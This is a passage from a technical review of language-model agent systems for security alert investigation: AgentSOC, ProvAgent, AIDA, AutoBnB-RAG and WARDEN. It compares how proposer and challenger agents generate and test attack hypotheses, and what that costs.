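Several research systems have a component that writes attack hypotheses and other components that test them against logs or a map of the network. AgentSOC and ProvAgent, both from 2026, use language models to write the hypotheses and come closest to a proposer agent, which the Hugging Face incident did not test. Both systems' tests draw on what the defenders already know, which affects which hypotheses survive.

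### Generators built on stored knowledge

Software that generates attack hypotheses is older than this use of language models. In *ATHAFI*, Puzis, Zilberman and Elovici (2020) describe a framework that uses a database of past attacks. They filled the database with malware and techniques from ATT&CK, then added file fingerprints, addresses and other traces from two threat-information services. The generator takes the traces found so far in a case, looks up the associated malware and techniques, and assembles a complete attack scenario. Investigators can then search for the parts of the scenario that nobody has seen yet. The generator could combine the 307 pieces of malware in the database in new ways, but it built scenarios only from parts already recorded there.

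In *APThreatHunter*, Abdelwahed, Shafee and Espasa (2025) instead used a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. They modelled what a malicious Android app can do, such as exploit a flaw or gain access to the camera, and set two goals, financial fraud and surveillance. Their system infers the phone's state from an app's permissions and its requests to the operating system, and the planner looks for up to ten routes to a goal. A planner can find a sequence of steps that nobody has recorded, but only by combining actions already in its model. Abdelwahed and colleagues leave novel threats to future work.

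APThreatHunter found possible threats for 7,331 of 8,849 real malware samples. The test included no harmless apps, so it doesn't show how often the system would flag one by mistake. Such mistakes could be a problem because, under one of its rules, two common requests, one to read data and one to map memory, are enough to infer that an app has exploited a well-known Linux flaw.

### AgentSOC's three hypotheses

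*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a language model to write the hypotheses. In the paper's example, a finance employee's account requests a login ticket for a finance database that it has never used before. Software adds context to the resulting alert, including the database's importance, which it rates 9 out of 10. The model then writes several hypotheses based on ATT&CK techniques and gives each a confidence score. Next, a program checks each hypothesis against a graph of the network's machines, the connections between them and each account's privileges. It discards any hypothesis that needs a connection or privilege missing from the graph.

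| Hypothesis | Model's score | Result of the graph check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is misusing the employee's credentials to move to another machine | 0.74 | Feasible: a network path exists and the account's group may use it |
| Someone is abusing login tickets to gain higher privileges | 0.52 | Feasible if the target machine holds more privileged credentials |
| Harmless misconfiguration | 0.21 | Rejected: no service or task is associated with the account |

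The scores add up to 1.47, so they are not shares of one total. Roy and Singh describe them as measures of how strongly the alert and known ATT&CK patterns support each story. The total might exceed 1 because the two attack stories could both be true. But even if the scores were probabilities of overlapping stories, they would leave at most 0.05 for explanations not on the list, because credential misuse and a harmless misconfiguration exclude each other here and together take up 0.95. AgentSOC itself assigns no score to unlisted explanations.

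The graph check removed the only innocent hypothesis, misconfiguration, by looking for a service or task connected with the account. A misconfiguration could also produce the alert in other ways. The model didn't list the possibility that an employee who had just taken on new duties was opening the database for the first time. The check would have had trouble distinguishing this from an attack anyway, because the network path and group permission that make credential misuse feasible also make the employee's own login feasible.

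AgentSOC then ranks possible responses by multiplying an estimate of how well each would contain the attack by 0.7 and subtracting 0.3 times the estimated harm to the business. Isolating the employee's workstation scores 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599, ahead of disabling the account at 0.498 and monitoring events at 0.105. The formula has no term for how likely the attack is. With the same estimates, isolation would still rank first if the model had given credential misuse a score of 0.1, provided that hypothesis passed the graph check. An unlikely but serious hypothesis from a proposer could therefore lead AgentSOC to isolate a machine, although its design sends responses with a high projected business impact to a human first.

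Roy and Singh ran a small test of AgentSOC, using 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory and a synthetic network of 50 nodes, and worked through one case in detail. The alert in that case is dated 2023, but Los Alamos published the logs in 2015, so at least part of the case is invented. AgentSOC carried out no live response. The whole process took about half a second, nearly all of it spent on the call to the model. Roy and Singh did not measure how often the model's list included the true explanation, and they excluded detecting attacks on previously unknown flaws from the system's scope.

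### ProvAgent's Leader

In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) tested a more developed system on recorded attacks. The system starts with a provenance graph, a record of how processes, files and network connections acted on one another. A conventional detector learns how each named program normally behaves and raises an alert when, for example, a web server starts behaving like a file-search tool. Four language-model agents then investigate. The Analyst compares each suspicious item with harmless counterparts and decides whether to accept it as an indicator, meaning a process, file or address that belongs to an attack. The Investigator works out what each accepted indicator did and sends suspicious neighbours in the graph back to the Analyst. The Leader tries to explain the attack as a whole, and the Reporter writes it up.

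The Leader's main tool is the kill chain, a standard sequence of attack stages that runs from reconnaissance and the initial break-in to the theft of data. The Leader arranges the indicators along this sequence and looks for gaps. If an intruder moved between machines but nothing shows how they got the passwords, the Leader proposes that they stole some and sends the other agents to look for evidence. It can also propose that an indicator is a false alarm because it doesn't fit the sequence. Every hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that some search could turn up evidence against it. The Leader adds new possibilities, whereas the Adversary in AIDA, a system by Tsegai and colleagues, challenges a thesis already put forward and retrieves no evidence itself.

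Across seven datasets, ProvAgent's detector caught between 4% and 60% of the attack items, leaving many for the agents to find. It also raised 1,941 to 10,272 false alarms per dataset. Some rival detectors caught more attack items but raised far more false alarms. On one dataset with 118 attack items, MAGIC found 115 and raised 394,906 false alarms, while ProvAgent's detector found 71 and raised 6,574.

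Yan and colleagues ran the agents on five attacks from a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA's account of the attacks contains 49 indicators, and the detector had found 14 of them. The agents' investigation raised the total to 33 with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 with GPT-5.2, an average increase of 160.7%. OCR-APT, an earlier system that mainly prunes its initial alerts, started with 13 indicators on two of these attacks and ended with 4 or 6, depending on the model.

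This is a large gain, though DARPA's account is public and the models may have read it in training. The gain consists of further traces, missing from the initial alerts, of attacks that ProvAgent was already investigating. Yan and colleagues do not report that any of these traces involved behaviour absent from ATT&CK. An investigation that has correctly identified a break-in can more than double its indicators without adding an alternative explanation of what happened.

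No experiment removed the Leader's hypothesis loop, so the gain could have come mostly from the Investigator, which works outwards from each indicator without any hypothesis about missing stages. Yan and colleagues instead removed the harmless examples that the Analyst uses for comparison, which are either items with the same name or items with similar behaviour. With one kind missing, the system still found 15 or 18 of 22 indicators on three attack days, depending on which kind was removed, against 16 for the full system. With both missing, the Analyst kept accepting odd but harmless items, and the Investigator kept sending it more. The search never reached the point where the Leader could step in, and it ran until it exhausted its computing resources. An agent that proposes ideas therefore needs a sound way to reject them, or its own output can overwhelm it.

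The rules that keep the Leader's search finite also limit what it can propose. Each hypothesis must refer to an indicator the Analyst has already accepted, and the Leader is instructed to name a particular node in the graph when it asks for more investigation. These rules allow techniques missing from ATT&CK, as long as they connect to such a node. But if the attacker in the invented cookie case had copied the cookie from the employee's home computer, the Leader would have nowhere to direct a search, because that computer sends no logs to the company and has no node.

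The investigation stops when the kill chain has no gaps left that the agents can investigate, or when the testable hypotheses run out without producing new indicators. If the attack still makes no sense, the Leader treats the remaining findings as false positives. This is the opposite of a residual, because evidence that fits none of the hypotheses counts as evidence that there was no attack. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the kill chain can fail on novel attacks that reorder or blur its stages. They also assume that all of a day's alerts belong to one campaign, so the Leader could combine the activity of two intruders into one false account.

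### Activity that the alerts missed

Microsoft's researchers have come closer to measuring whether this kind of questioning finds things that an investigation would otherwise miss. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that tens of thousands of organisations use. The agent collects a timeline of activity around an incident. A planner then forms candidate explanations, including harmless administrative work, and sets tasks to look for evidence for or against them. In a second round, the agent can also examine accounts and machines that the original alerts did not mention. The component that gathers evidence ignores the existing alerts, which might otherwise bias it towards finding an attack.

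Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, hid every alert from one phase of each attack, such as the initial break-in, and checked whether the agent could recover the activity from the remaining records. With GPT-5.4, the agent achieved a recall of 66%, and 97% of its findings were correct. When a model judged each row of the timeline separately, without the planning loop, recall fell to 44% and only 64% of findings were correct. The loop of forming and testing hypotheses therefore worked much better than judging records one at a time, but the comparison doesn't show how much the hypotheses themselves contributed, because the simpler version lacked the whole loop. The hidden activity had also originally set off alerts, so existing detection tools could already recognise it.

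In live use, the agent produced new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Customers graded 1,088 alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Microsoft's experts reviewed 1,764 alerts and found that 83.7% recovered a missing attack stage and 88.8% implicated something new, such as another account or machine. The experts judged novelty against the incident's original alerts, so behaviour they counted as new may still be listed in ATT&CK, whose categories the agent uses to label its alerts.

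Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a discovery that nobody had asked for. The company's system has a Director agent that asks questions, expert agents that answer them and a Critic that reviews the answers. The alert concerned a command that turned out to be part of legitimate monitoring. An expert agent judged the handling of credentials secure, but the Critic noticed that an earlier process had exposed a credential, and the Director turned the investigation towards it. Slack says that its agents often make unprompted discoveries, but it gives no count. The exposed credential was a weakness that an attacker could have used, rather than attacker behaviour.

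### When a feasibility check is wrong

A language model can write a convincing attack story that relies on a connection the network doesn't have, and a feasibility check will remove it. But the check will also remove a true story if the connection exists and is missing from the network map. Suppose a proposer puts the true explanation on the list in 90 cases out of 100, up from 80, and the check wrongly rejects it one time in ten. The check then removes it in nine of the 90 cases, which leaves 81 and cancels nearly all of the gain. The error rate could well be higher for the attacks a proposer is meant to add, because intruders look for forgotten servers and leftover permissions, and those are what a map is most likely to lack. A check would also have rejected an escaped AI test as the explanation if its map showed the test environment as sealed off.

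A system can also reject true hypotheses if it treats an empty log search as stronger evidence than it is. When a specific search finds nothing, the framework by Puzis and colleagues keeps the hypothesis but lowers its rank, whereas ProvAgent discards hypotheses that its agents can't support. Agents often miss evidence that exists. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eleven language models investigated 370 cases built from reconstructed attacks. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the available logs could establish. The models were following up leads, not testing a set list of hypotheses, but the result suggests that discarding unsupported hypotheses would eliminate many true ones. *SherAgent* (Li, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce this kind of error by broadening its searches when events are missing from the logs.

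AgentSOC can keep a hypothesis and note the condition it depends on instead of rejecting it, as it did with the login-ticket hypothesis. It could also have kept the harmless misconfiguration, noting that this was possible only if the records of services and tasks were incomplete. An analyst could then have checked whether they were.

### What each extra hypothesis costs

Keeping more hypotheses means running more searches. Suppose a company has 1,000 alerts a day, almost all of them harmless, and each hypothesis takes four searches to test. If using a model to write each search and read the results costs 2 cents, every additional hypothesis per alert adds 4,000 searches and $80 a day. The cost triples if each hypothesis leads to two follow-up hypotheses. Testing can also turn up misleading evidence. The last column of the table assumes that testing each false hypothesis has an independent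 5% chance of turning up something that looks like support, and leaves out the follow-ups.

| Hypotheses per alert | Searches per day | Cost per day | Cost per day with two follow-ups each | Harmless alerts per 1,000 with a false lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,000 | $240 | $720 | about 140 |
| 10 | 40,000 | $800 | $2,400 | about 400 |
| 20 | 80,000 | $1,600 | $4,800 | about 640 |

The searches probably cost less than the time analysts spend on false leads. If an added hypothesis is true for one alert in 100,000, it will be true about once every 100 days. Testing it for that long costs $8,000, far less than the $4.4 million that Freitas and Gharib quote as the average cost of a data breach. But the tests also produce about 5,000 false leads in that time. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each, that is more than 800 hours of work for one real attack, which the searches might still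 miss.

Working systems limit the time and money spent in different ways. The Microsoft agent stops after two rounds and caps the number of tasks according to the incident's priority. Investigating a single incident takes a median of 28 minutes and costs a median of $2.04 for the language model. Collecting the timeline takes 89% of the time on average, so testing another hypothesis against the same timeline should add little delay. However, the agent collects no more data once it starts testing, so it can't find support for a hypothesis whose traces are outside the timeline.

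Some research systems are cheaper. Li reports investigations that cost less than $0.10 and take under four minutes. ProvAgent's lowest cost was $0.06 per day of logs, although three days of logs from a different dataset cost $9.38 with GPT-5.2. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis, reports an average of 233 seconds over 60 real alerts. It lists as a limitation that investigations occasionally widen their scope, which is a defect in a tool meant for quick triage but something a proposer would do deliberately.

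Puzis and colleagues can't feasibly test every attack in their database, so they rank the hypotheses and start with those that have the most support in the existing data. This is sensible when the list is good, but it works against a proposer of new explanations. Nobody will have looked for evidence of a new explanation, so it will tend to rank near the bottom and may never be tested.

### The search for a worst-case proposer

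None of these systems prompts an agent to propose the most damaging explanation the evidence allows, and no published security system appears to do so in live investigations. AgentSOC prompts its model for plausible attacks. ProvAgent's Leader reasons from the attacker's point of view, but it looks for the steps needed to complete an account of the attack, which may not be the most harmful ones.

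Some agents play the attacker outside investigations. Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis sets attacking agents against defending ones, according to Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats*. The attackers try techniques that resemble those of real intruders, and the defenders check whether existing detection systems catch these techniques and look for better rules if they don't. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the agents can run real commands in a simulated copy of Amazon's internal systems, and that engineers can check the agents' reports against the resulting logs. Such a system could add attacks to the stock of known behaviour before an intruder uses them, but it does not look for the worst possible explanation of the evidence from an actual alert.

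Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built a simpler prototype, described in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, in which a red agent proposes an attack on a described system and a blue agent plans a defence. The red agent is the most explicit attack proposer among these systems because it chooses its own targets and methods. In the survey's example, it starts with a known flaw in version 2.4.49 of the Apache web server. But the two agents only exchange text and neither searches any logs, so the prototype never tests a proposal against evidence.

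## AIDA and AutoBnB-RAG: agents assigned to disagree

Researchers have published results for three systems with challenger agents, which look for faults in another agent's verdict. AIDA sorts recorded security alerts, AutoBnB-RAG plays a card game about break-ins, and WARDEN investigates alerts in a working security centre. The researchers didn't count the explanations the challengers added, but their results show how often the challengers changed an outcome and, for AIDA and WARDEN, in which direction.

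### What ALERT-BENCH measures

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH before they designed AIDA. They took four days of records from a public dataset of attack scenarios and replayed them through Wazuh, software that collects logs and raises alerts. The system under test receives a single alert. It can then fetch related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, check for unusual patterns and look up hosts. It must then either escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it. The dataset labels the events that belonged to the attack, and the researchers score the system's decision against these labels, which the system can't see.

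Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 come from attacks, and two activities account for nearly all of those: guessing directory names on a web server (126) and scanning a WordPress site for flaws (94). Service scanning accounts for three and an attempt to gain higher privileges for two. The largest group of harmless alerts is 433 successful logins to a mail server.

ALERT-BENCH doesn't measure coverage, because the only possible answers are attack and harmless. A system gets full credit for escalating a scan even if it is wrong about the scan's purpose, and scanning is among the most familiar things attackers do.

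The first five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested did poorly. The best, which was also the simplest, made a single pass with at most three searches and dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Its F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of escalated alerts that are attacks), was 0.744 out of 1.

### The case against self-review

In two of the five designs, the model reviewed its own verdict with its earlier reasoning still in context, and both did more harm than good. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its first answer. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to check its first answer, answers them and then revises.

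| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by the review | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before the review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after the review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

The two reviews erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. It had retrieved no new records in 74 of its 95 changes, so most of them came from reinterpreting the same evidence. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

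Tsegai and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should work in a separate context, without seeing the reasoning that produced the verdict. Tests outside security partly support this. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often overlook mistakes in their own output that they would correct if someone else had made them. On average, models overlooked 64.5% of these mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked 41.4%.

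In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session reached 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session's score could easily be chance. A later paper that reuses these data, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), adds that the fresh reviewer also lacked the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Reviewing repeatedly in one session looks like a bad idea, but a fresh session has not yet been shown to beat a single self-review.

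### AIDA's four roles

AIDA divides an investigation among four roles, which share a record called the ledger. Three of the roles are language-model agents.

The Strategist decides what evidence to look for. After at most five searches, it must commit to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with supporting evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed, so that an error isn't mistaken for an empty result.

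The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis with its confidence, and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can't run searches, but it can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that specific missing information could change the verdict. The Judge then reads the thesis, the objection and the evidence, and either decides or orders another round of searching, up to three rounds. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate, and evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to dismiss.

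The Adversary's job, according to its prompt, is quality assurance, and it may agree with the thesis. The human devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments, by contrast, had to argue an assigned side. The prompt also includes an instruction to present an alternative explanation if the evidence supports one. This instruction is the part of AIDA most likely to lengthen the list of explanations.

### Seven logins in three minutes

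Tsegai and colleagues present one case step by step. The alert was for a successful login to the mail server by a user named rebecca.blake, from an address inside the company. Wazuh rated its severity 3 out of 15.

The Strategist found seven successful logins to the account from that address within three minutes. It thought this was too fast for a person and looked more like a script, matched it to the ATT&CK technique Valid Accounts, and proposed escalating with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected with a strength of 0.85, because the ledger contained no failed login and no login from outside, and the Valid Accounts label would fit any successful login. A mail program that kept reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed with the Adversary and correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

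Besides criticising the thesis, the Adversary offered a harmless explanation that the thesis had not mentioned, a reconnecting mail program. The evidence didn't prove this explanation. An intruder on a compromised office computer could have left the same seven logins by reading Blake's mail with a script and a stolen password. The Judge accepted the login history as complete enough, and nobody examined the computer at that address.

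### What the Adversary changed

On all 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 and missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier design. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks. With GPT-4.1, an investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents on average.

The Judge overturned the Strategist's thesis in 31 cases and was right each time, because the Strategist had recommended escalating a harmless alert. The published figures are therefore enough to calculate how AIDA would have scored if it had accepted every thesis from the Strategist.

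| | Strategist's theses | After the Adversary and Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 218 | 218 |
| Attack alerts dismissed | 7 | 7 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 43 | 12 |
| Precision | 84% | 95% |
| Recall | 97% | 97% |
| F1 | 0.897 | 0.958 |

The entire reduction in missed attacks occurred before the Adversary read anything. Much of it may be due to the Strategist's instructions, which describe dismissal as the riskier decision, suggest other searches when the first ones find little, and warn that the alert's text may be the only trace a scan leaves. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario, but did not test the effect of the Strategist's instructions separately.

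The Adversary raised no strong objection to any of the seven wrong dismissals. It had little chance of catching three of them, because their alerts came from log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number. The other four are too few to show whether this kind of agent can catch a missed attack.

The Adversary's ability to report missing evidence also had no visible effect with GPT-4.1, because the Judge never ordered a second round. The prompts may explain this. Under their prompts, the Adversary should object more weakly when evidence is merely incomplete, and the Judge should treat an objection below 0.4 as near agreement. The Judge could therefore treat a warning about missing evidence as near agreement. The Adversary's objections were either very weak or very strong, at most 0.2 in the 1,216 cases where the Judge upheld the thesis and at least 0.8 in the other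 31.

Other models made more use of further rounds, with mixed results. GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong theses in those rounds and made no correct ones wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong.

### Removing one role at a time

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA with some of its roles removed, using 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks. Without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens largely determines the cost.

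| Agents used | Attacks caught, out of 54 | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the Adversary lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.946. The 95% interval for this difference runs from a loss of 0.061 to a gain of 0.020, so, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that the Adversary helps. Without it, AIDA caught two more attacks, which raised recall from 0.926 to 0.963, but it also raised three more false alarms. It used less than half the tokens. This version was better if a missed attack is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and AIDA's own prompts describe a missed attack as substantially worse. But these differences amount to only two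 or three alerts, and another run might reverse them.

Removing the Judge had a clearer effect. F1 fell to 0.895, and the interval for that loss, 0.008 to 0.131, excludes zero. When the Adversary made the final decision, it escalated nine harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system. An agent that looks for faults seems to need another agent to decide how much those faults matter.

No version of AIDA showed the Adversary the Strategist's reasoning, so the experiments also don't establish that hiding it made a difference. AIDA corrected 31 wrong verdicts and spoiled no correct ones, while Self-Refine corrected 16 and spoiled 79. That gap could be due to Self-Refine's different starting verdicts, its different instructions or its lack of a separate Judge.

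In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI agent that attacks test systems and reports their weaknesses. A second model checked the agent's findings, and software enforced its decisions. Removing this stage lowered median precision from 0.471 to 0.353 but did not significantly change recall. The stage discarded 6.2% of the findings that a model had judged to be real.

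### When every role agrees

A second attack scenario, wardbeck, contained a wider range of attacker behaviour, including password cracking and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 (about 6%) were attacks, a smaller share than in the first scenario. With the same prompts, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and reached an F1 of 0.927. The Adversary and Judge again corrected the Strategist on mail logins, in seven cases.

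The attack alert that AIDA missed was one step in a sweep through a web server's directories. The Strategist searched the logs for the exact path in the alert. That path appeared only once, so the search returned only the alert itself. A search by the sender's address could have shown many similar requests. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the dismissal.

The Adversary was allowed to object that evidence was missing, and that objection would have been appropriate here, but it had only the evidence the Strategist had found. Hiding the Strategist's reasoning doesn't make the evidence independent, because that reasoning had already determined what to search for.

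Adding more critics doesn't necessarily solve this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to refute the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The equivalent in AIDA would be to let the Adversary run its own search, which the current design does not allow.

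### A card game about break-ins

AIDA's Adversary works alone and only after the thesis is complete. *AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) instead tested teams whose members all argue during the investigation. The teams play Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for training people to respond to security incidents.

An agent called the incident captain holds four hidden attack cards, one for each stage of an intrusion: getting in, gaining wider access, communicating with the outside and removing data, and keeping a way back in. Five defenders hear a description of the situation and have ten turns to reveal all four cards. In each turn they agree on one of 12 procedures, such as reviewing firewall logs, and the captain rolls a 20-sided die. Four of the procedures add 3 to the roll, and a total of 11 or more is a success. A successful procedure reveals a card only if it can detect that kind of attack.

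The dice limit how well any team can do. Even a team that chose a suitable procedure every time would need four successes in ten rolls to win, which it would get in about 83% of games with no bonuses and 97% with a bonus on every roll. The actual teams, all using GPT-4o, won only 20 to 33% of games without outside information, so their choice of procedures must have caused more of their losses than the dice did.

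Liu and Anwar also tried two forms of retrieval, in which the captain looks up information after a failed attempt and shares it with the defenders. One form used 125 web pages, more than half of them from Wikipedia. The other used 100 invented news stories about incidents, written from combinations of the game's cards.

Liu and Anwar created the argumentative teams by changing the role descriptions of two decentralized teams, one of generalists and one of specialists in areas such as network traffic. Each team had five equal members and no leader. The new descriptions also required every member to challenge colleagues' suggestions and offer alternatives, so the fair comparison is with the original decentralized teams. Each team played 30 games in each condition.

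| Team | Wins without retrieval | Wins with web pages | Wins with news stories | Total wins, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, decentralized | 10 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Generalists, argumentative | 7 | 13 | 14 | 34 |
| Specialists, decentralized | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 |
| Specialists, argumentative | 9 | 14 | 16 | 39 |

The decentralized and argumentative teams each won 73 of their 180 games. With this many games, chance could hide a true difference of about ten percentage points either way, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Liu and Anwar nevertheless suggest that critical roles contributed to success, citing how much the argumentative teams improved with retrieval. But the other teams improved too. Across all eight kinds of team in the study, the average win rate doubled from 27% without retrieval to 54% with the news stories.

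In an earlier study of the game, *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, Liu (2024) examined 12 lost games and found that several teams kept choosing procedures with a dice bonus when the situation called for something else. A good critic should notice that habit, so there was reason to expect more from the argumentative agents. Perhaps they did notice it but couldn't suggest anything better, since all five used the same model and had the same information. Teams may also give objections little weight when every member has been told to object.

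How the captain runs the game adds some noise. In one game that Liu and Anwar publish turn by turn, the captain counts a roll of 10 with a bonus of 3 as a failure, although the same roll succeeds in another game.

### Why the game can't reveal unlisted behaviour

The deck's 46 attack cards can make 15,288 different four-stage attacks, but every attack consists of prewritten cards. A defender who thought of an attack with no card would gain nothing, because the captain could never have drawn it. Defenders only have to choose a procedure that detects the attack, not name the attack they suspect, so a team can succeed by luck.

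Liu and Anwar also had agents investigate three real incidents from June 2025, including an attack on Gluestack, a set of software packages that programmers build into their apps. The agents revealed all four stages of each incident. But the researchers had first translated the incidents into cards, such as "Supply Chain Attack", which left out anything without a matching card. A centralized team, with a leader and no argumentative roles, played all three games. Liu acknowledges that the game can't fully reproduce the changing tactics of real attackers.

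### WARDEN's challenger at work

Of the three systems, only WARDEN has results from a live security centre. Zane ran it at the company where he works, on 60 alerts that analysts submitted between May and June 2026. The system closes known false alarms automatically and gives the rest to an investigating agent, which scores each alert from 0 to 100. A score below 30 means a false alarm, one above 70 means a real attack, and anything in between goes to a human. A challenger reviews the verdict if the score is in the middle range, the alert is very severe, or it concerns something especially harmful such as ransomware.

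WARDEN called the challenger for 35 of the 60 alerts. The challenger changed the score in four cases and the verdict in none.

| Verdict, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Needs human review | 30 | 45 |
| Needs human review | 40 | 30 |
| Real attack | 92 | 82 |
| Needs human review | 32 | 45 |

The challenger's prompt partly accounts for this restraint. The challenger is instructed to generally agree when the investigator has gathered varied evidence and reasoned consistently, and to adjust by no more than ten points for a minor gap. It may suggest a more harmless or more serious interpretation only if the evidence makes that interpretation plausible.

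Zane considers the challenger useful even though it overturned nothing. In the other 31 cases it corrected references to ATT&CK techniques, pointed out gaps that the investigator then filled, and offered alternative explanations, some of which lowered the severity of an alert. The challenger's output has a separate field for alternative explanations, so they should be countable, but Zane doesn't report how many there were or whether any turned out to be right.

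The thesis describes one review in detail. An administrator had removed 13 accounts from the most powerful group on a company's network within about two seconds. The investigator found that most of the accounts belonged to former staff or suppliers, and that a vulnerability scanner had also held these privileges by mistake. It left the case for a human because it couldn't find the record showing which computer the administrator had used. The challenger took 48 seconds to agree. It named the same missing record as the only important gap and corrected an ATT&CK reference, but added no new explanation.

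Investigations with a challenger took 5 minutes 14 seconds on average, against 3 minutes 9 seconds for those without. The challenger may not account for all of that difference, because WARDEN calls it for the harder cases. Each review also used about 25,000 tokens. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 results as good, but Zane doesn't separate the ratings of cases with and without a challenger. Zane also had no independent record of which alerts were real attacks.

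### Challenging a verdict and adding an explanation

In the invented case of the copied session cookie, a challenger could object that a session starting without a password is unlikely under all three listed explanations, which would be a reason to increase the residual. A proposer could instead suggest the copied cookie directly, even if nobody had noticed a problem with the favoured explanation, that the employee was travelling.

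AIDA has no residual category for unlisted explanations. If its Adversary refutes the case for an attack, the Judge can order more searches, but it must eventually rule the alert either an attack or harmless.

A challenger can also help widen the search by removing bad ideas that proposers produce. AIDA's review stage removed 31 of the Strategist's 43 false alarms. If a challenger could do as well with a proposer's false leads, analysts could consider many more hypotheses. But it may also reject true ones. Suppose again that a proposer raises coverage from 80 cases in 100 to 90. If the challenger then discarded about 6% of the true explanations, the rate Moutesidis measured for real findings, coverage would fall to between 84 and 85, preserving nearly half of the gain. The challenger might reject a larger share of true explanations for unfamiliar attacks, which usually have less evidence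 to support them.

Neither AIDA nor WARDEN tests the kind of challenger that would be closest to a proposer. Whenever the investigator proposed dismissing an alert, this agent would have to name the most serious attack that could have left the same evidence and a search that would reveal it. AIDA's Strategist proposed 986 dismissals, of which seven were wrong, so the agent would have questioned about 140 dismissals for every missed attack. Based on the tokens the Adversary adds, this might cost about 7 cents per alert, or $10 per missed attack, not counting the extra searches and the time analysts would spend on false leads.

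## Combining several models or methods

In AIDA and AutoBnB-RAG, a single language model plays every role, so the agents may all miss an explanation that the model tends to overlook. An ensemble, a group of models or procedures that examine the same case separately, might miss fewer. Any improvement would depend on how often its members miss the same explanations and on how the ensemble handles an explanation that only one member proposes.

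### Pooling and voting

An ensemble can pool every explanation its members propose, or take a vote and keep only those that most members propose. In the invented case of the copied session cookie, suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of listing the cookie explanation. If the models err independently, at least one lists it in 83% of such cases. Three or more list it in only 16%, so a majority vote would do worse than a single model. Voting helps when each member is usually right, but most members will miss the explanations that investigations tend to leave out.

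The 83% comes from multiplying the members' miss rates. If m1 to mn are the chances that each of n members misses the true explanation, and their errors are independent, then:

P(all miss) = m1 × m2 × … × mn

If five members each have a 0.7 chance of missing the cookie and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.17, so the chance that at least one thinks of it is about 0.83. When errors are not independent, the chance that two members both miss is the first member's miss rate, m1, multiplied by the chance that the second misses given that the first has. That conditional chance is higher than the second member's overall miss rate, m2, if the two models tend to miss the same cases.

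Suppose that in half of the cookie cases there is so little evidence that no model would list the cookie explanation, and in the other half each model has a 60% chance of listing it. Each model still lists it 30% of the time on average, but at least one of the five now lists it in only 49% of cases. Adding more models could never raise that above 50%.

### Five methods on the same alerts

ALERT-BENCH provides the counts needed for a real calculation. However, its agents only escalate or dismiss alerts, so a miss here is a dismissed attack rather than an explanation left off a list. The figures in this table follow from the counts and scores that Tsegai and colleagues published for their five investigation methods.

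| Method | Attacks missed, out of 225 | Miss rate | False alarms, out of 1,022 harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt (one pass, up to three searches) | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
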